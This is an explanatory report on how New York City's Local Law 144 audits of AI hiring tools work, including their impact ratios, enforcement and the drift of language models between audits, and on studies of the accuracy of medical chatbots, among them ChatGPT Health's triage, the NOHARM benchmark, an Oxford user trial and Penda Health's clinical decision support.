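Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the results for each group and the source of the data. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A standing notice on the careers page meets this requirement. Applicants can request a different selection process, but DCWP's rule does not require the employer to offer one.

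The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unaudited use is a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

An audit has to report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of applicants who advance, and then an impact ratio:

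Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 30 of 100 women and 48 of 120 men advance, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a common federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination, but the guideline is a rule of thumb and not a legal test.

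Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms that the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the impact ratio is 0.94 when the pass rates are 35% and 33%, but 0.33 when they are 3% and 1%.

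Many tools score people without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This rate can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, then 15% of men and 5% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33.

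The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so even a flawless one would not answer the age claim against Workday.

### What employers have published

The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for hundreds of hours. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software does not score people, so 2% is not a compliance rate, but such a wide gap suggests that many employers with scoring tools have posted no audit.

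Some employers may also have skipped the yearly repeat audit. The researchers found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them. The other employers may instead have stopped using their tools.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain many ratios (the sample audit in DCWP's rule has 23), so many audits will include a low one even if low ones are rare. Some low ratios will occur by chance, especially in small groups.

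Missing data makes the published ratios less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Employers must report the number of these applicants, but DCWP doesn't let auditors infer their race or sex.

In the example above, suppose 20 more applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 30 of 120, or 25%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.63. If all 20 were women who advanced, the rate would be 50 of 120 and the ratio 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that for 70% of the ratios, the true value could be below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others,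 the figure fell to 28%.

An employer can also rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Those employers may hire for different jobs and set different cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analysis.

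If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. At least one audit used random numbers as applicants' scores, so it did not measure how the tool treats people.

### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under DCWP's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

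The law applies, for example, when a score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview and a work sample count for 30% each. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and cuts the work sample to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the law may not apply, even though the same software still scores the same people.

Outsiders can't see these weights, and a manager looking at a dashboard of scores may not know them either. Like some UK employers that spoke to the ICO, a New York employer could mistakenly believe that its tool only supports a human decision, and so conclude that the tool needs no audit.

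Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". When an employer posts nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Employers also have a reason to read the rule narrowly. Posting a ratio of 0.75 gives future plaintiffs evidence. An employer can avoid this by considering its tool exempt and posting nothing, which, at least until recently, carried little risk of a fine.

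### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

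DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Fixing the hotline would only partly solve the problem, because DCWP asks people who complain to include the tool's name and type, and applicants who never received a notice are unlikely to know either.

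DLA Piper reports that DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of tools. Demonstrations could be the most useful, because they would let the department check an employer's claim that its tool is exempt.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025, but enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the DCWP to be more aggressive in general under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026, and notes that the department has more money and staff. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, but it doesn't change what private employers must do.

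### What an impact ratio leaves unexplained

Even a complete audit of this kind only compares how often groups advance or score well. It doesn't show why a tool rejected a particular applicant. A tool that penalises career breaks and one that penalises women's names could both produce a ratio of 0.75.

Groups of real applicants can differ in qualifications, so a low ratio does not prove bias, and a ratio of 1.00 can hide bias against a better-qualified group. A paired test would avoid this problem, but Local Law 144 does not require one. Tracing a low score to a specific input takes further experiments or an examination of the model's activations.

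### How an audit goes out of date

An employer can rely on an audit for a year, but the language model inside the tool may change sooner. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured such changes with a simulated investment task. Models read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations, and each model judged every combination 25 times. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five companies. The last round also used five other pitches.

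Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting service that Facchini used had withdrawn DeepSeek's.

GPT-4.1 still had the same dated name and received identical prompts, but its preferences had changed. The advantage it gave founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage it gave French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The overall pattern differed significantly between the two dates, though no single change passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later gave an elite advantage of 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs is less likely to explain the change. The cause remains unclear, partly because the 2025 records don't show which model answered.

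The newer models from all four companies also favoured elite founders, though not always in the same way. DeepSeek's older model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund elite founders, and it gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points but the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000, so an audit of the amounts alone would have recorded an improvement.

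None of the contracts that Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The companies' stated notice periods for retiring a standard model ranged from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their own policies promised six. On 8 October 2026 Google announced in an online changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model's responses did not mention the switch.

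The study was about investing rather than hiring, and an elite degree is not a protected characteristic like sex or race. But the study also varied the founder's gender, and the advantage for women rose from 0.19 to 0.54 standard deviations between DeepSeek's two models. A change of that size in a hiring tool could make last year's impact ratio useless.

Local Law 144 doesn't make clear whether updating a hiring tool requires a new audit, because neither the law nor DCWP's rule defines when an updated tool counts as a new one. For example, an employer that obtained an audit of Workday's Spotlight in June 2026 and switched to the new language-model version in August could apparently rely on the old audit until June 2027. The published summary of the audit doesn't have to include a version number.

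Facchini proposes that a change of model trigger a new audit, and that every response identify the model that produced it. A vendor or employer can also run a model with published weights on its own machines, so that the model changes only when that company decides to change it.

### The software around the model

A hiring tool can also change while its language model stays the same. Instructions, memory, document search and safety filters affect what the model receives and what the user sees, and different companies may control them. In *Caught in the Cascade*, Neumann and Singh argue that auditors miss these "middle layers" because they test either the base model or the finished product.

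In their example, a user tells a mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed, and the chatbot's memory adds recent messages about deadlines. This activates instructions for workplace counselling, and a safety filter then escalates the case as potential burnout. Each component may work as intended, but together they turn a passing remark into a high-priority case.

Something similar could happen in hiring. Suppose a program that extracts text from CVs drops one of an applicant's jobs, leaving an apparent two-year gap, and the vendor has instructed the model to prefer continuous employment. The model marks the applicant down. A test of the base model would find no fault, because the model followed its instructions. An audit under Local Law 144 covers the whole tool, so it could detect the effect if such errors hurt one group more than another. But the impact ratio would not show that a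 job was missing or which company should fix the problem.

Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that access to the base model's weights would not solve this, because the surrounding software can stay hidden. They rely mainly on reasoning and hypothetical examples, so their paper does not show how often such interactions harm people.

### Hiring rules elsewhere

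Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses of it, as the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain. The Illinois ban applies to the outcome, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires only an audit and disclosure and leaves discrimination to other laws.

California also relies on its general discrimination law. State rules in force since October 2025 confirm that this law covers automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers' obligations there as increasingly complex.

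Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that imposes duties on developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions such as hiring. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 amid calls for a rewrite, so the 2024 text may not reflect employers' current duties.

The EU's AI Act classes most AI used to screen job applicants as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A company that offers a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements and monitor it throughout its lifetime. Continuous monitoring suits a changing model better than a yearly audit does. But as Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for changes to a model that the company gets from someone else, so the company may have to discover such changes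 itself.

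## How accurate and how safe chatbots' medical answers are

An audit of a hiring tool compares groups of applicants because nobody knows in advance who would do the job best. Medical advice is easier to grade because doctors can agree beforehand on what a patient with certain symptoms should do, then check a chatbot's answer against that. Some of the best-known error rates, though, depend on how researchers handled cases where doctors disagreed.

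### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT, for a small group of users on 7 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could connect their medical records, their Apple Health data on sleep and movement, and apps such as MyFitnessPal. The chatbot could then use their own test results to answer questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" OpenAI suggested using it to understand results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance options, but said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

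That disclaimer is narrower than it seems. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that physicians had helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. Someone with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital therefore gets advice that OpenAI has trained the model to give, even if the company doesn't call it a diagnosis.

On 23 July OpenAI opened the product to adults in the United States, on free and paid plans, and stopped confining it to a separate space in ChatGPT. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside that space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, and it asks for permission each time unless the user turns the prompts off. OpenAI warns that records may be out of date, for instance by listing a drug the person no longer takes, and that ChatGPT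 can make mistakes.

OpenAI also changed its privacy promise. In January it said it would not train its foundation models on any conversation in Health. The July promise covers only connected data and the conversations that use it, so a chat about symptoms that doesn't use any records follows the user's ordinary training setting. Fortune (2026) noted at the launch that OpenAI did not describe the product as compliant with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, which doesn't cover consumer health apps.

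OpenAI sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to clinical organisations. In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that can operate other healthcare software.

### The triage test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the first independent test of ChatGPT Health's triage in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Three physicians set the correct urgency for each one, using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

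The researchers then ran every scenario in 16 versions, which gave 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: monitor the problem at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

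The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said it had trouble with cases where timing mattered, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). It often overestimated or underestimated how long a patient could wait. It told 64% of patients who only needed rest at home to seek further care, such as an appointment, but sent none of them to the emergency department, Healthcare Brew (2026) reports.

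In one asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes the same pattern in other test cases. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the error in the advice.

The test also covered suicidal thoughts. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to show an alert directing people at high risk to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. The alert appeared less reliably when a user described how they intended to hurt themselves than in lower-risk scenarios. This is a serious defect, because a specific plan is a sign of greater danger. The 60 scenarios included only three pairs of mental-health cases, so the test can't show how often the alert fails in this way.

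OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company disputed the method because ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and because it was still in limited release while OpenAI worked on its safety. The first point is a fair criticism of the triage results, since the prompts told the model to pick an option even if it would normally ask something first. It is a much weaker defence of the suicide alerts, because a person who has described a plan has already supplied the information that matters.

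### Where the 52% comes from

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues re-examined the Mount Sinai team's released data and ran the scenarios on six other models. They found that only four of the 60 scenarios had the emergency department as the single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each condition appeared once with measurements, such as laboratory results, and once with symptoms alone.

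ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of its 64 answers (51.6%) to four scenarios, each presented in 16 versions. It under-triaged in 28 of 32 asthma answers (88%) and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis answers (16%). The headline figure of 51.6% averages these two rates and leaves out strokes and allergic reactions, which the tool handled well.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues next tested whether the format affected the result. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original exam-style prompts. They also gave them the same scenarios rewritten in a patient's words, with no facts added or removed, and asked for either a free-text answer or a single letter. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four categories. The table shows how many of 12 answers, two from each model, sent the patient to the emergency department.

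| Scenario | Exam-style prompt | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6* | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8* | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

*The two models that sorted the answers disagreed.

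The answers were less alarming than the 50% under-triage rate, which looks as bad as the original result. Every answer scored as under-triage recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. When a ketoacidosis case included no measurements, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring rules counted only the main recommendation, so this advice counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". A patient who followed all of it would probably reach hospital in time.

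Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter 4 times and recommended emergency care 25 times in its own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got it right every time in both formats.

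That leaves the symptom-only asthma case, which models under-triaged in every format of the main experiment. This is an error only if a patient who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to hospital immediately. The Mount Sinai physicians thought so, but the physician who checked a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not. That second opinion comes from one doctor who looked at very few answers on these scenarios.

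The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, and their main experiment used only one of the 16 versions of each scenario. In the original study, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies on that version. Many of the original failures came from the other 15 versions, in which details such as a dismissive friend could change the advice.

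### When the symptoms stay the same

Those 16 versions work like a paired résumé test, with the clinical facts held fixed. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports no significant effect of race, gender or access to care. But according to TechBriefly (2026), the confidence intervals were wide enough to allow clinically important differences. Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, which included medical triage, found no significant racial gaps either.

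Remarks that played down the symptoms had a large effect, though they added no new medical information. The odds ratio for a shift towards less urgent care was 11.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if a model had a 10% chance of giving less urgent advice, multiplying the odds by 11.7 would raise that chance to 57%.

This could produce unequal advice even if a model ignores race and gender. If patients in some groups, or their families, are more likely to downplay pain, those patients would get less urgent advice for the same illness. Keita and colleagues found that wording had a similar effect in hiring.

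Such details affect some models more than others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 versions of each of the two symptom-only emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 versions for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when the prompt played down the symptoms.

A patient's writing style had a smaller and less consistent effect. Across all 60 scenarios, the six models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time with the original prompts. With the patient's wording, they did so 84.4% of the time when they answered by choosing a letter and 78.7% when they answered freely. Plain language alone therefore did not lower their overall score. In free answers, scores fell by 9.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.5 for GPT-5.3 Instant, while GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models stayed within a point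 of their earlier scores.

Missing measurements mattered more. In free answers, accuracy was 84.7% for scenarios with objective data and 72.6% for those with symptoms alone. The models' mistakes leaned towards too much urgency when they had data, and were split about evenly between too much and too little when they didn't. People who have no glucose meter at home or haven't seen a doctor lately can often describe only symptoms. Income could plausibly affect the quality of advice in this way, although this experiment did not vary income.

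### NOHARM's test of whole treatment plans

Besides a triage decision, a doctor's answer usually includes tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presented NOHARM, a benchmark that scores the whole plan and has since been expanded. It has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties such as cardiology and neurology. The cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists, with details changed to protect patients. Each case also has ten variants with extra details that shouldn't change the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

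To build the marking scheme, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions for every case, and physicians narrowed these down to 4,249. Twenty-nine physicians then scored the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each case. Actions scored 7 or more belong in the plan, so leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action scored 3 or less, which does not belong in the plan, is an error of commission. Actions scored 4 to 6 are uncertain and have no harm rating.

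The further an action's rating is from the midpoint, the more severe the error. Omitting an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, counts as potentially severe harm only if all three physicians agreed that the harm would be severe. Otherwise the error is classed at a lower level.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist, and made no errors under the marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended giving her drugs to prevent a reaction and then giving the next infusion more slowly.

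The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools, which look up medical articles or guidelines before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one potentially severe error. The clinical search tools usually did better than the general models. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, which is worrying because a doctor may not notice a missing test as easily as a strange prescription.

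Some of these omissions are less serious than they sound. The software that marked the plans often counted an action as missing if a model had implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The marking was otherwise fairly reliable, since the software agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. The researchers also scored a plan to do nothing, which produced potentially severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model did better than that.

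**Comparison with doctors.** The researchers also asked 101 US generalist physicians to write plans for the same cases, sometimes with AI help. The leading models scored higher on their own than the physicians did, even when the physicians used GPT-5.4.

The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the plan is appropriate) with recall (how much of what the experts wanted is in it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

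Severe items count 24 times as much as mild ones. A short plan from a doctor that is entirely correct but covers only 40% of the weighted actions would score 0.57. A longer plan from a model, with 85% precision and 70% recall, would score 0.77 despite containing some bad advice.

Physicians may lose points for not writing down warning signs that they would discuss in person. They got nearly the same instructions as the models, though, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the result is about writing complete plans for cases in which someone has already gathered the facts. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that human clinicians still do better than models in real-world triage. His claim is compatible with the result because much of triage consists of finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned.

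### Potential harm and injured patients

A severe-error rate of 10% in NOHARM does not mean that one patient in ten gets hurt. Several things have to happen between a bad answer and an injury:

Expected injuries = answers × share with a severe error × share of those errors that someone acts on × share of those actions that cause injury

If 10% of 1,000 answers contain a severe error, people act on 40% of those 100 errors, and 5% of those actions cause an injury, two patients are injured. The 40% and 5% are invented and are not measured by NOHARM, which assumes that someone follows the chatbot's plan exactly as written, with no doctor to add a missing test and no patient who seeks a second opinion.

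The cases were also hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and most were not urgent, so the rate could be lower for everyday questions. It could also be higher, because the researchers added missing details to the cases, while a patient at home may leave out an important one. The researchers advise against reading the scores as rates of real clinical events.

Other tests define a bad answer differently. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. The study tested versions of Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are now old. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". Differences in the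 questions and the marking may explain the gap between 5% and 20% as much as differences between the chatbots do.

### What newer models score

OpenAI measures its progress on health answers with HealthBench, in which physicians list what a good response to each question should contain. More than 260 physicians, who between them have practised in 60 countries, advised the company on its health answers. In July, OpenAI announced that every GPT-5.6 model had outperformed GPT-5.5 on a harder version, HealthBench Professional. It also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

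The announcement gives no scores, and a higher average would not show how often the worst answers occur. HealthBench Professional is based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, so it tests advice to patients less directly. OpenAI helped write the marking schemes, trains its models for health conversations and chooses which results to publish. Its claim of progress is still plausible, because *First, do NOHARM* found GPT-5.4 the strongest model under one set of instructions in April 2026, and OpenAI's models kept their high marks when the researchers used Claude or Gemini to grade them.

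The gains on the Mount Sinai scenarios are small. With the original prompts, the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested scored between 80.8% and 85.8% on the 60 scenarios, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health. Better instructions seemed to help more than newer models. When the researchers told the models to judge how serious a condition was separately from how soon a patient must be seen, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, though only in a single run.

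The six models did not include GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI named when it expanded the product in July. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that would meet OpenAI's main objection. Researchers would script the patient's replies in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score only its final advice. The same method could check whether the suicide alert appears when a user mentions a plan late in a conversation.

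## What patients and clinicians do with a chatbot's advice

A good answer helps a patient only if the patient gives the chatbot the right facts, picks out the useful part of the reply and acts on it. Benchmarks such as NOHARM leave out all these steps. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested these steps with members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

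### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, with conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

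Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

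The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
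| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users succeed, this means about 47% of the control group do. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and all tended to choose less urgent care than the patient needed.

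Choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the condition, because a patient with a blood clot can get to hospital without knowing what is wrong. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so someone who copied a model's choice exactly would still often have been wrong. Accuracy fell to under 44% when people used the models, a much smaller drop than the one for naming conditions, from 95% to under 35%.

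### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary facts. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers.

On average, the models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and participants listed 1.33 in their final answers. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those the participants listed. Participants thus did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

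Participants didn't use many of the models' good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants named one afterwards.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed mistakes and redirected the conversation, but one explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

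Standard tests would not have predicted these failures. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions, while participants scored below 20% in the scenarios. When the researchers had a language model play the patient instead, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it.

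Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing ChatGPT Health with scripted conversations. These can show whether the model asks good questions, but not whether a person would understand and follow its advice.

### Whether newer models would help

All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

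A chatbot that reliably asks about missing symptoms could fix the first failure, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT Health works this way. It would also have to give one clear recommendation, because users were poor at choosing from a list. Studies of professionals suggest that better models may not be enough. In the NOHARM comparison, physicians with AI help did worse than the leading models. Bean and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

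The trial's results may also not reflect how real patients behave. The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to persist with a confusing conversation, but they also weren't distracted by fear or pain. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well. Chatbots might have a greater advantage over search for rare ones.

Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage yet. That is sensible for anyone deciding whether to go to hospital, though the trial found no sign that chatbot users chose worse care than people who looked things up in other ways.

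### An AI check on clinicians in Kenya

GPT-4o did better in a different role at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends a clinician's notes so far to a language model each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician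 can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

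The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

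The alerts had little effect in the first month. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could count the problems that would have triggered a red alert. Clinicians who saw the alerts left such problems unresolved only slightly less often than those who didn't. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of problems left unresolved fell, and the tool's effect on errors grew.

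Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

### The randomised follow-up

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether fewer errors on paper make patients healthier. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

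The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Any benefit from the tool is therefore likely to be small.

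98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, so the tool had little room to improve the result. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefit for patients is much harder, particularly in everyday primary care.

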